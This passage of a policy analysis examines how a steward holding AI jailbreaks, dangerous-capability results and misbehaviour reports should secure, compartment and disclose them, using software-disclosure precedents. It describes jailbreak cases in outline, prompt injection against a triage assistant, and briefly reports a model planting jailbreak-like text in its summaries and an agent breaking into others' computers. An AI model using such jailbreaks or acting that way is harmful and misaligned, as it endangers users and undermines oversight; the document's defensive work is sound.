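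| No technical details that would let others rebuild the flaw | Makers send general information at first, though this could sometimes be enough | Mostly |
| Strict limits on who sees unfixed flaws | ENISA must require need-to-know sharing, and teams can delay sharing | On paper |
| An exemption for good-faith research | Only exploitation by a malicious actor triggers the duty to report | Yes |

The lawmakers did the most to address concerns about researchers and leaks, and the least to address spying. The exceptions let a team withhold a report from a counterpart that might fail to keep it secure, but the Commission's rules give no equivalent ground for withholding one from a well-protected counterpart that might use it for spying. The exceptions also don't restrict the team that first receives the report, which always gets everything the maker sends.

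Some national incident response teams are close to intelligence services. In ENISA's *List of CSIRTs Designated as Coordinators* (2026), Denmark's entry links to the website of the Danish Defence Intelligence Service. TF-CSIRT's directory entry *CFCS* names the same service as the host of the Danish Centre for Cyber Security. The liaison officer ENISA lists for Hungary works under the Special Service for National Security.

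None of this shows that either country has misused a report, and there are good reasons for the arrangement. CFCS's *About Centre for Cybersecurity* presented the Danish centre's position inside the intelligence service as a source of special knowledge about threats. A team that knows what foreign hackers are planning can give better warnings. But a maker can't tell whether information also flows from the response team to the people who break into other countries' systems.

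The maker also has little choice about where to report, because the law determines the country. If a maker reported to an intelligence-linked team and invoked the exception for a country's essential interests, that team could be the only government body with the full report. This is less likely because the maker itself would have to invoke the exception, though a government could pressure it to do so.

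### Why an AI steward could hide more

The EU system has a protection against hoarding that a repository of AI findings would not automatically have. The maker usually sends the report, so it already knows about the flaw and has to fix it. If someone else reports an exploited flaw, Article 15 requires the national team to tell the maker without undue delay. An agency can use the flaw in the meantime but can't easily stop the maker from fixing it.

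An AI steward would often know about flaws that the affected developer didn't. Amazon researchers, for example, found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. If a member reported a finding like that only to the steward, the steward could withhold it from the developer. It could also withhold what it learns by comparing reports, such as that a jailbreak of one company's model also works on those of three others. Requiring the steward to tell every affected developer promptly, with no exception for intelligence purposes, would remove much of this opportunity. Article 15 would be an incomplete model for this rule, because its duty to tell the maker doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and many jailbreaks found by testers would be of that kind.

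The best argument for fast reporting is that when attackers are already using a software flaw, telling a government team reveals little that they don't already know. That argument is weaker for jailbreaks found by a developer's own testers, because attackers may not know about them. Sharing these jailbreaks quickly still helps other developers check their own models, but the government doesn't need a copy for that.

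A state would be more tempted to misuse some types of finding than others. A government may be able to get a less restricted version of a model from a domestic developer, and would then have little need for a jailbreak. Jailbreaks for foreign models would be more useful, as would inputs that take control of an AI agent on someone else's computers. Elicitation methods could help a state get more out of any model it has, and it could use them without anyone having to delay a fix.

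### Public body, intelligence-linked body or industry group

One advantage of a public body is that a law can limit what it does with the findings, and courts or legislators can check that it complies. The EU's experience suggests that lawmakers may leave out the most important limit unless members insist on it. Members might also worry more about penalties like the export controls on Fable 5 than about spying. A developer that saw a rival penalized this way might hesitate to tell a public steward about a jailbreak of its own model.

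The Cyber Resilience Act gives some protection to those who report. Reporting alone can't increase a maker's liability, and a voluntary report can't create new obligations for its sender, except in criminal investigations. But national teams must give regulators the information they need to enforce the Act. An AI steward could copy these protections and also keep regulators out of its repository, although shutting them out would make negligent developers harder to catch.

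An intelligence-linked steward would probably be better at keeping secrets and recognising foreign attacks. But the conflict of interest would then sit inside one organisation, where a senior official could settle it in private. This is a realistic possibility in the US, where the Pentagon's technology chief is designing the channel through which developers will report incidents. That doesn't make the Pentagon the steward, and nobody has announced that it will be able to use the reports for its own operations. Still, members would have good reason to ask for a written answer on whether it could before sending a payload.

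An industry group has no spies of its own, and the Frontier Model Forum already lets its members use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which is the kind of rule the EU's critics asked for. But the rule is hard to enforce. The members are rivals, and one could use another's elicitation methods to improve its own model without anyone else noticing. Outsiders can't tell whether members follow the rule.

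Governments could also make demands of a private steward. The introduction to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act lists, as a possible supplier risk, a foreign state that can access any company's data and impose intelligence duties on it without democratic checks. A steward in such a country would face the same demands, whatever its own rules said. Members would need to consider where the store is kept and who can legally force the steward to open it, as well as who runs it.

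Members could catch some misuse themselves. If a developer gave a jailbreak only to the steward, and the same prompt then appeared in the developer's records from an unfamiliar account, the developer would have reason to investigate. But a state that used the finding on a downloaded model, or learned from an elicitation method, would leave no trace in those records.

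## What access controls and compartments does a steward need?

Members can write rules for how a steward may use their findings, but the steward also needs controls that make the rules hard to break. How strict those controls should be depends on who is likely to attack the repository.

### Whom the store must withstand

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five categories and defines five security levels, each meant to stop the attackers in the category with the same number. Model weights can take up terabytes, so a thief has to move a lot of data without anyone noticing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the levels to the techniques that developers use to build better models. This version is a better guide for a steward, because most jailbreaks would fit on a page and these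 techniques can be just as easy to carry away.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that watches computers for intrusions |
| 2. Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3. Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Formal compartments, monitoring of what passes between them, background checks on new staff |
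| 4. Leading state hackers, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Two-person access, separate encryption keys for each compartment, computers cut off from the internet |
| 5. Leading state hackers, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-vetted staff, nobody working across the most sensitive compartments |

The budgets are for the attacks, not the defences. The hackers who broke into F5, described by unnamed sources as Chinese state hackers, probably belong in category 4. A steward with working jailbreaks for several leading models should expect similar attackers. The most capable countries can run more than 100 operations of this size a year, so they can attack targets that aren't top national priorities.

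An amateur could still steal everything a steward holds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and staff who fall for a trick. The intruder at Mozilla got in with a reused password.

At Level 5, staff would handle the most sensitive material only inside isolated, shielded buildings. They might have to live on site, and they would need permission to travel to some places. Different compartments would use different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not expose them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the main drawbacks are delay and lost flexibility. The buildings can take years to construct and approve, and the restrictions would still apply when systems were down. Level 5 is therefore a poor fit for a steward that may have to warn five companies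 overnight.

Level 5 also calls for staff vetted under one country's security clearance system, or an equivalent, with no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. A steward would probably need help from that country's government, which might want to exploit the findings. Foreign members might also be unable to use the store. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5 into a practical standard, but is aimed at AI data centres rather than a small organisation that holds documents.

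Level 3 for the whole store and level 4 for payloads seems a more realistic target. Even level 4 would disrupt a large AI developer, whose researchers have to exchange ideas all day, but a steward with 30 people in one building should find it easier to implement.

The levels are based on expert judgement rather than on evidence from attacks against organisations that had reached them. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the original report, and 20 took part in the later study. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states.

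### Before the steward stores a finding

Suppose the developer of the invented homework assistant reports its spreadsheet jailbreak to the steward.

The steward should collect as little as possible. The developer could send a description of the gap and one prompt that demonstrates it, and keep the logs and the finished essays. A steward rarely needs the model's answers, which in a weapons case may be the most dangerous part. It never needs working passwords, though SAFE's draft would have members preserve credentials as evidence. A thief who breaks into the steward can't take what it doesn't hold, but can still try to steal the member's copy. Analysts also lose any clue that was only in the full logs.

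Next, the steward replaces the developer's name with a random number. Separate staff keep the list that matches numbers to names and use it when the steward has to send a warning. As with NASA's aviation reports, removing the name makes a leak less embarrassing for the developer, but it doesn't make a leaked jailbreak less dangerous. Somebody also has to check that the prompt doesn't mention the product.

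The steward then splits the report in two. The index entry goes into a system that members can search over the internet, and the payload goes into a separate system with its own accounts and encryption keys. A stolen index password would open only short descriptions, whereas the password that Mozilla's intruder used opened full reports of unfixed flaws. An index entry that gave the cause would still be enough for a skilled attacker to work out the payload. The steward could leave the cause out while the finding is live, but engineers at other companies would then learn less from the entry.

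### Working with payloads

At level 4, computers that run the most sensitive work have no connection to the public internet, and data moves on and off them only through strictly controlled transfers. This suits payloads because a member can encrypt one so that only the offline system can decrypt it, and the computer that receives it over the internet never holds a readable copy. An intruder who spent two years in the steward's office network, as one did in F5's systems, would find only encrypted copies of the payloads.

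Isolation does much less against insiders. Schulte could steal the CIA's tools from a separate network because he worked on it. Malicious software can also arrive on a USB stick, so level 5 requires two people for each physical transfer and checks of the contents before and after it. Someone would have to be in the building to open a payload, which could delay an urgent warning at night.

Analysts should work on payloads inside the steward's system, where they can search and compare records but can't download them. SOMAR, an archive of social media data for researchers, hosts some restricted datasets that approved users can open only in its own computing environment. Blocking downloads would make it hard for someone to copy an entire store, as happened with the US diplomatic cables. It is less effective for short findings, because an analyst who memorised one jailbreak every working day would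 have more than 200 after a year.

Some payloads have to leave the steward's building. A member may need the exact prompt to test a fix, and few developers would put an unreleased model in the building to run the test there. The steward can send that member the one prompt without giving them access to the rest of the store.

Exporting many payloads at once should require two people. This stops a lone thief, or an outsider with one stolen password, but not two colleagues working together. A patient thief could also avoid the rule by taking a few payloads a day, so the system should count everything each analyst has opened over several months, not just one day's downloads.

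The two-person rule has to cover administrators and backups as well, since Schulte's theft relied on both. Level 3 includes administrator privileges that expire automatically after a set period, which might well have ended Schulte's open session before he used it.

### Noticing a theft and limiting the damage

The steward should record every access to a finding, and someone other than the administrators should review the records. A log can show what a thief saw, as Mozilla's did, though it can't block the theft. Schulte deleted hundreds of log files, which would have been much harder if the CIA had written them to media that nobody can overwrite, as level 4 recommends. The steward should also keep logs for several years, because F5's intruders stayed quiet for longer than many companies keep their logs.

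Log reviews may miss an analyst who steals only findings they have good reason to open. At level 4, staff with powerful access have to take holidays and rotate roles periodically, so that a replacement can notice anything odd.

Decoy records can catch some of the thieves who get past log reviews. The steward invents a jailbreak, files it among the real ones and asks members to set an alarm for anyone who types it into their models. The steward can also give each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest doing this by making small changes to training recipes. With a jailbreak, varying the description would be safer than varying the prompt, because a changed prompt might not work.

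Decoy records won't set off an alarm if a spy only reads them or tries them on a downloaded model. Very few people should know which records are decoys, because anyone who knows can avoid them. Honest analysts may therefore waste time on the decoys.

The steward should delete payloads routinely, for example once every affected member has confirmed its fix, but it can keep the index entries. If 1,000 payloads arrive each year and the steward deletes none, a thief could take 5,000 after five years. If it deletes each one after an average of 90 days, a thief would find about 250. Deleted files often survive in backups, but the steward can encrypt each payload with a separate key and destroy that key, which makes every copy unreadable.

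Deletion wouldn't have helped much against Mozilla's intruder, who could read new reports as they arrived. Deletion also makes it harder to check whether an old jailbreak works on a new model, but the member that found the jailbreak could keep the original prompt for those checks.

Finally, outsiders should test the controls. At level 4, independent assessors look for ways around each compartment's boundaries, such as a wrongly set permission. They might catch a mistake like the one that let intruders into F5. Checking paperwork would achieve much less, since the network that Schulte stole from met every agency requirement. An audit can't find mistakes made after it ends. Auditors who read real payloads also become insiders, so the steward could have them test the system with invented records.

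### Limits on AI tools

If a steward uses an AI assistant to sort its reports, the assistant needs limits too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access may reveal information to people who aren't cleared for it. For example, an analyst who can open only one company's reports might get another's by asking the assistant. The assistant should have no more access than the person using it, and should carry no memory from one compartment to another.

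Level 4 also bans AI coding assistants that send data to an outside company. This matters especially for a steward because its members make many of the leading assistants, and using a member's model on that member's servers would send that company its rivals' findings. The steward would need a model that runs on its own machines, probably a downloadable one, which might be less capable.

A report can also interfere with the assistant if it contains a prompt that works on the model reading it, or text that causes the model to label a severe finding as trivial. The assistant should have no internet access and no ability to send, delete or release anything, and a person should make the final decision about severity. The steward shouldn't train the assistant on payloads, because the trained model might reproduce them for someone without clearance.

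These limits contain the damage a misled assistant could do, but they don't stop it from overlooking an important finding, and staff may not have time to check thousands of reports it has marked as minor.

### Fifteen compartments

A *compartment* is a part of the store that only people cleared for that part can open. Suppose a steward has five members and keeps each one's jailbreaks, dangerous-capability results and misbehaviour reports in separate compartments, making fifteen in total. Each compartment holds 100 findings, and two of the steward's 30 analysts work in each. Every analyst has an independent 1% chance each year of stealing everything they can open. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example.

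One corrupt analyst could take all 1,500 findings without compartments, but only 100 with them. The chance that at least one analyst steals something is about 26% a year either way, but compartments reduce the expected loss from about 390 findings a year to about 30.

The expected loss depends on how many people can open each compartment, not on the total number of staff. A steward with only ten analysts could assign two to each compartment if each analyst covered three compartments. It would still expect to lose about 30 findings a year, although a single thief could now take 300.

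The separation fails if the fifteen compartments share an administrator account or a backup that gives access to all of them. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every computer in one still can't read the others.

### What the compartments hide

Suppose three members' assistants have the spreadsheet gap. Three pairs of analysts each see only one company with a strange bug in its filter, so nobody notices the pattern or tells the other two members to check their products, although finding such patterns is a large part of the steward's job.

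Separating findings by type also hides patterns that span more than one type. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its own summaries. A steward would file that case under misbehaviour, where analysts working on jailbreaks couldn't see it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a way to pass information between compartments. In their invented example, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different data. At level 3, she never sees the recipe. Instead, someone cleared for it writes a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe, and the system logs the transfer. This works because she knows the recipe exists and what to ask, but an analyst who has seen one company's spreadsheet bug has no reason to ask about two others.

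Comparing index entries can reveal connections that nobody thought to ask about. If members use a fixed list of terms to describe each weakness, including the type of input and the safeguard that failed, a program can compare the entries from all fifteen compartments and report that three look alike. This won't work for jailbreaks that nobody can explain, because their entries would contain too little to compare.

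A program in the offline store could compare the payloads themselves and output only the numbers of similar records, but whoever controlled that program could reach every compartment. Another option is to use cryptographic methods that don't rely on a trusted steward. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a DNA screening system that compares orders with a list of dangerous sequences while both stay encrypted.

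A small cross-cleared team is the most flexible solution, because people can notice similarities that a fixed list of terms would miss. Suppose the steward adds three people to its 30 analysts, with the same 1% chance of theft:

| Arrangement | Most that one person can take | Expected loss per year | Who can see a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments, no extra team | 1,500 findings | 390 findings | All 30 analysts |
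| Fifteen compartments, no extra team | 100 | 30 | Nobody |
| Fifteen compartments, and a team cleared for all jailbreaks | 500 | 44 | The team, for jailbreaks only |
| Fifteen compartments, and a team cleared for everything | 1,500 | 74 | The team |

Even with a team cleared for everything, the expected loss is less than a fifth of what it would be without compartments. But the table understates the risk because it counts every finding equally, and the team would know which weaknesses several companies share. Level 5 would forbid such a team for the most sensitive compartments. As a compromise, the team could read every index entry but open payloads only when entries match, and only in pairs.

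A steward with fifteen compartments would probably do better to make some stricter than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tighter boundaries around techniques that work in many settings or stay useful for a long time. For a steward, those would include elicitation methods and transcripts with usable weapons instructions. Ordinary misbehaviour reports could share one compartment, where any analyst with access could spot patterns across them.

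### Rules on use at the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has published rules on what members may do with findings once they have them. It allows nine uses:

- detecting threats
- responding to incidents
- testing models
- improving safeguards
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access
- finding and fixing weaknesses in a member's own systems
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
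- developing safer models, for example by generating training data to close a known safety gap

The rules are hard to enforce because engineers who are allowed to use a rival's elicitation method to test their own model can't forget it when they move to product work, where the rules forbid using it.

The published list also doesn't limit how many of a member's staff may read a finding, or require anyone to delete it. Some conditions on sensitive research data go further. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data*, a guide for researchers who use data from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that the terms may restrict who sees the data and where researchers store it. The terms may also require researchers to report unauthorised access and to return or destroy the data. A steward could ask the same of its members.

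### Tiered access at IBBIS

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to sensitive material from a study published in *Science* in October 2025. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, describes the study and the access scheme. The researchers used AI tools to design altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as ricin, on a computer, and some of these got past the screening software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The researchers worked confidentially with the manufacturers and others on a fix, and published only after it was widely adopted.

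Before publication, the researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations about what to release. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted to hold more back. The researchers then sorted the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. The WBHM public radio report *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* also says that IBBIS decides who has a legitimate reason for access.

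A steward could use a similar system, with index entries in the lowest tier and elicitation methods or weapons transcripts in the highest. Vetting should keep out strangers and people with weak cover stories, but an approved researcher could still leak the material or have their computer hacked. IBBIS increases this risk by sending approved users the data rather than having them work on it inside its systems.

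The steward's job would also be harder than IBBIS's. IBBIS looks after material from one study, and manufacturers already had a fix when the study came out. A steward would receive new findings every week, many of them still exploitable. A committee that took a month to review each request would be too slow for an urgent jailbreak.

The IBBIS scheme also includes provisions in case the steward fails. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for storage and access reviews indefinitely, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. The scheme also allows restrictions to be lifted when the risk falls. A steward that depends on members' annual fees could run out of money while it held hundreds of findings that were still dangerous, so it should settle in advance who would take over the payloads or destroy them.

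### Controls that no AI steward has documented

Like the Frontier Model Forum's February update, its May 2026 brief gives few details about security. It doesn't describe any of these controls:

- separating contributors' names from their reports
- keeping payloads apart from index entries
- storing payloads offline
- letting analysts search payloads without copying them
- requiring two people for bulk access
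- logging and reviewing access
- planting decoys
- deleting payloads on a schedule
- outside audits

No other AI steward appears to have documented these controls publicly either. The Forum may already have many of them in place. It has good reasons to keep some details private, such as which records are decoys, but it could publish the number of people who can open payloads, the deadline for deleting them and the date of the last outside test without helping an attacker much. Companies deciding whether to join could then judge its security on more than a general assurance.

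## Who should be told about a finding, and when?

A finding helps other developers only once the steward shares it, but every recipient then holds a copy that someone could steal. The rules for releasing findings therefore matter as much as the security of the repository. If the steward sent every finding to every member, it would lose most of the benefit of keeping them in separate compartments.

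### What each recipient needs

Several groups may need to know about a jailbreak, but only some of them need the payload:

| Recipient | What it needs first | When it might need the payload |
|---|---|---|
| The developer whose model has the weakness | The payload, so that engineers can reproduce the problem | Immediately |
| Other developers who may have the same weakness | A test for exposure, meaning a way to check their own models | If they have the weakness and can't find the cause |
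| Governments | An index entry, with the severity and the expected date of a fix | If a public body has to test its own systems or respond to an attack |
| Vetted researchers | An index entry | If they are studying why a type of jailbreak keeps working, preferably inside the steward's system |
| The public | A general account of what went wrong and whether the fix works | Almost never |

The steward can test members for exposure in two ways. It can tell each member what to check, such as whether its filter reads the whole of an uploaded file. That may be enough information for an engineer to find the gap, but it may also be enough for a skilled attacker. Or the steward can try the jailbreak on each member's public product and contact only the companies where it works. The other members aren't told anything, although the prompt will be somewhere in their logs. The steward can't test unreleased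 models this way.

An exposed developer may also want a defence, such as a classifier that another member has already trained to block the jailbreak. Sending the classifier instead of the prompt creates fewer copies of the prompt. A thief could still probe the classifier to learn what it blocks, but that would take more work than reading the prompt.

The order changes for the other kinds of finding. If a misbehaviour report describes an agent breaking into someone else's computers, the victim needs to know first, because only the victim can fix the weakness the agent used. Hugging Face needed the details of the July attack more urgently than any rival of OpenAI did. A dangerous-capability result may not reveal a weakness that any developer can fix. A government might need it most, for example to decide whether hospitals should prepare for more cyberattacks. It would need the score and a rough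 idea of the test's reliability, but not the elicitation method.

### Deadlines and labels in software security

Under *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, and the two agree on an embargo. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, the embargo typically lasts 90 days. The maker writes a patch during that time. The flaw then becomes public, and the researcher usually gets credit and payment. The deadline puts pressure on makers that would otherwise leave the flaw unfixed.

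When a flaw affects several makers' products, a go-between can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has taken in reports of flaws since 1988. It arranges fixes among the affected makers and publishes advisories afterwards, so no single maker can suppress a finding indefinitely.

Security teams also label the information they share. The Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of labels, tells recipients how far they may pass something on:

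- Red: only the individuals who received it.
- Amber+Strict: people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- Amber: people in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know.
- Green: the recipient's wider professional community, but not the public.
- Clear: anyone.

Red would be too restrictive for most payloads, because the person who received a prompt couldn't show it to the engineer training the classifier. Amber+Strict would suit a payload better, and Green would suit many index entries. The labels depend on trust because they can't stop anyone from forwarding a document. They also don't cover how recipients may use the information, so a steward would still need rules on use like the Frontier Model Forum's.

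A 90-day deadline works less well for AI findings. It suits cases where the maker can write a patch in that time and publication will encourage customers to install it. People who use a model on the developer's servers have nothing to install, so publishing the details helps them much less. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that weaknesses in machine-learning systems are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, though they can be easy to exploit. A developer could think it had fixed a jailbreak when it had only blocked one wording.

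Some findings never become safe to publish in full, such as jailbreaks for downloadable models and transcripts with usable weapons instructions.

For other findings, 90 days is too long. Some specialists told Infosecurity Magazine that disclosure windows must shrink because advanced AI tools find software flaws so quickly, and some consider the 90-day embargo effectively dead. Josh Bressers of the security firm Anchore was less definite, but thought coordinated disclosure was at least unhealthy because it relies on so much human work. A steward has little reason to give a developer three months if the developer can train a classifier in under three weeks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

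A steward could publish a general account of a finding by a fixed date, even if the weakness was still live, and release the payload only if a review found that this would do little harm. Slow developers would still face publicity, and attackers would get less help. But it is hard to write an account of a live weakness that informs the public without giving away the cause.

### The complaint about confidentiality agreements

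Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies have kept the secrecy of coordinated disclosure but dropped the deadline. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are fixed. OpenAI's equivalent programme requires participants to keep all prompts, findings and communications confidential. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

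A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak may therefore have to choose between never disclosing it and posting it on social media. Some researchers may also publish to force a fix or to retaliate against a company. In May 2026, Microsoft condemned the publication of six flaws in its products before patches were available. Someone who claimed to have published them wrote that Microsoft had deleted the account they used to report flaws, refused to pay them and threatened them. Infosecurity Magazine could not verify those claims.

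As Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, the agreements protect against a real risk, because criminals could use a jailbreak published before the developer had fixed it. Even a fixed jailbreak might work on another company's model, or work again with new wording. These risks are a good reason to keep the prompt secret but a poor reason to hide that the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave can't show how many findings the agreements have kept from other companies, so their evidence supports a complaint about the terms better than any estimate of the damage.

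They propose narrower confidentiality agreements that would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the weakness or a set period had passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already works roughly like this. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

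Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's two programmes differ because of outside pressure, since the company had just lost the use of Fable 5 for more than two weeks. This is plausible, but the harms also differ. Weapons instructions can stay dangerous after a fix, whereas in the Fable 5 case weaker models could already provide the same help.

One longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Telling all the developers at once is fair and quick. Telling governments then creates more copies of the details while the weakness can still be exploited, and, as with the EU's reporting rule for software flaws, the recipients may be unable to do much with the information. An index entry would usually be enough for governments.

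An early system for sending one report to many companies now exists. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. They found that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI requires only six answers, offers up to 30 fields, and prepares a single report for all affected developers, coordinators and databases. When it launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

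Zhu and colleagues say that an attack on one AI system will often work on others. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) similarly treats universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one company's bugs. But companies' defences differ widely, which suggests that many prompts won't transfer unchanged. If a tool sent each report to every possible recipient, some companies would therefore get working jailbreaks for their rivals' models and nothing to fix in their own. FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on what the report describes, but a reporter may not know which other models are vulnerable. A steward that could run tests would be better able to choose the recipients.

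### Early warnings to Microsoft's partners

Microsoft has long given security companies details of flaws before it releases patches. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) lets these companies prepare protections for their customers, many of whom take time to install a patch. Partners sign a confidentiality agreement and may not make or sell attack tools. They must send Microsoft feedback on the information after 10 days, and report after 30 days which flaws they built protections against.

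In March 2012, code that attacked a Windows flaw appeared online two days after Microsoft patched the flaw. Microsoft's *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) said the code appeared to match information that the company had given its partners. According to SecurityWeek, parts of the code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. The public code could crash a computer but not give an attacker control of it, and customers who had installed the patch were safe.

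Microsoft investigated, and by May it had removed a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech, from its partner programme for breaching the agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). The markers helped to show that the information came from the programme. Marked copies would help a steward in the same way, but only if the thief published what they took.

Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft later suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers in 2021. A worldwide hacking campaign followed, which Microsoft blamed on a Chinese espionage group.

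In 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency responsible for designing and maintaining nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers and investigated whether a partner had leaked the flaws, but a spokesperson said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Nobody has publicly established that a partner was the source.

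Microsoft restricted the programme anyway. Since July 2025, partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government no longer receive code that demonstrates a flaw. This affects China, where a 2021 law gives anyone who identifies a flaw 48 hours to report it to a ministry. The affected partners get a general written description, which Microsoft initially planned to send at the same time as the patch. Its published rules now give each group of partners a different amount of notice:

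| Partners | Notice before the patches |
|---|---|
| Partners with a legal duty to report flaws | 6 hours, with general information only |
| Partners with no such duty and a proven record | 24 hours |
| Experienced partners who share threat data | 5 days |
| Invited partners who help to test Microsoft's guidance | Not stated |

Microsoft requires applicants to disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. A steward should ask its members to do the same, since a member in one country may have to hand over findings that a member in another can keep private. Companies in democratic countries may have such duties too, for instance under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so excluding every company that has one would leave very few members. The steward would do better to ask exactly what each member has to hand over.

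One confirmed leak and two suspected ones in 13 years are too few to show how often Microsoft's partners leak, and a partner that quietly passed flaws to a government might never be suspected. But the harm from a leak depends on how long recipients hold findings that can still be exploited. Most of Microsoft's partners hold them for hours or days, while members of an AI repository might hold jailbreaks for weeks. A steward with five members would have fewer recipients to watch, though.

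### An invented jailbreak from day 0 to day 90

Suppose five members make homework assistants, and those made by members A, B and C have the spreadsheet gap from the earlier example. Only A's testers have found it.

| Day | What happens | Who has the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends the steward a description and one prompt | A and the steward |
| 1 | The steward asks the other four members to check whether their filters read whole spreadsheets, and sends the government an index entry without company names | A and the steward |
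| 2 | B and C find the gap in their own products, and the steward sends them the prompt under embargo | A, B, C and the steward |
| 6 | A fixes its filter | No change |
| 12 | B fixes its filter | No change |
| 40 | C fixes its filter, after a first attempt that also blocked harmless spreadsheets | No change |
| 45 | The steward tries variations on all three products and none works. B, C and the steward delete the prompt | A |
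| 60 | Vetted researchers learn the cause | A |
| 90 | The steward publishes a general account, including how long the three fixes took | A |

D and E never receive the prompt, because they don't have the gap. The government knows about the problem from day 1 but holds little that would help a thief.

Now suppose the prompt appears on a public website on day 20. A and B have already fixed their filters, but C hasn't. The steward should tell all five members that day, and C should turn off spreadsheet uploads until its fix is ready, even though honest pupils will lose a useful feature for 20 days. Once C has turned off the uploads, the steward can publish a notice about the problem. The notice doesn't need to repeat the prompt or include anything else the steward knows, because a leak of one part of a report doesn't make the rest safe to publish.

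The steward also needs to find out where the prompt came from. If the wording matches the copy it sent to B and C, one of them may have leaked it, or someone may have broken into A, B, C or the steward. If the wording is different, somebody may have found the same gap independently. Until the steward knows, it should send new payloads only to developers who can't make a fix without them.

When someone is in immediate danger, the emergency services should be told first. Suppose C's records show on day 3 that a pupil used the gap to get instructions for a dangerous chemistry experiment and plans to try it that evening. Before telling the steward, C should call the emergency services and give them the pupil's name and address and a list of the chemicals. They don't need the prompt. All three companies should turn off uploads immediately, and A and B should search their own records for similar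 cases. None of them should have to wait for a committee. The 24 hours that California's SB 53 allows for reporting an imminent risk of death would be too long when the pupil plans to act that evening.

The hardest case is a company that still has no fix on day 90. The schools that pay for C's assistant have a strong claim to be told that it has a serious weakness, because they can stop using it. The steward could give C a final date and then warn the schools without explaining the cause. Extending the deadline for every slow company would remove the pressure to finish a fix on time.

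### Who decides?

Letting any one party decide alone when to disclose a finding is risky, because each has a reason to choose the wrong date. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may want credit, and the developer may want to avoid embarrassment. The repository's steward depends on its members' cooperation and perhaps on their money. A government might want to use the finding for its own purposes.

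Letting every holder of a finding publish it independently is also risky. Suppose publishing a certain prompt would do more harm than good. Five members each study the question honestly, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is justified. If any member can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. One mistaken member is enough, even if the other four are right. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The chance rises with the number of people who can publish, and with 100 people it would be over 99%.

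In this example, a majority vote would greatly reduce the risk of a wrong decision. At least three of the five members would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.1% if their mistakes are independent. The real chance would be higher, because they would all read the same report and could be misled by the same error in it.

Requiring unanimous agreement would instead let one mistaken member block a publication that would do good. If each member has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is again a 23% chance that somebody does. Members whose own products were at fault would also have a motive to object, so the true chance could be much higher.

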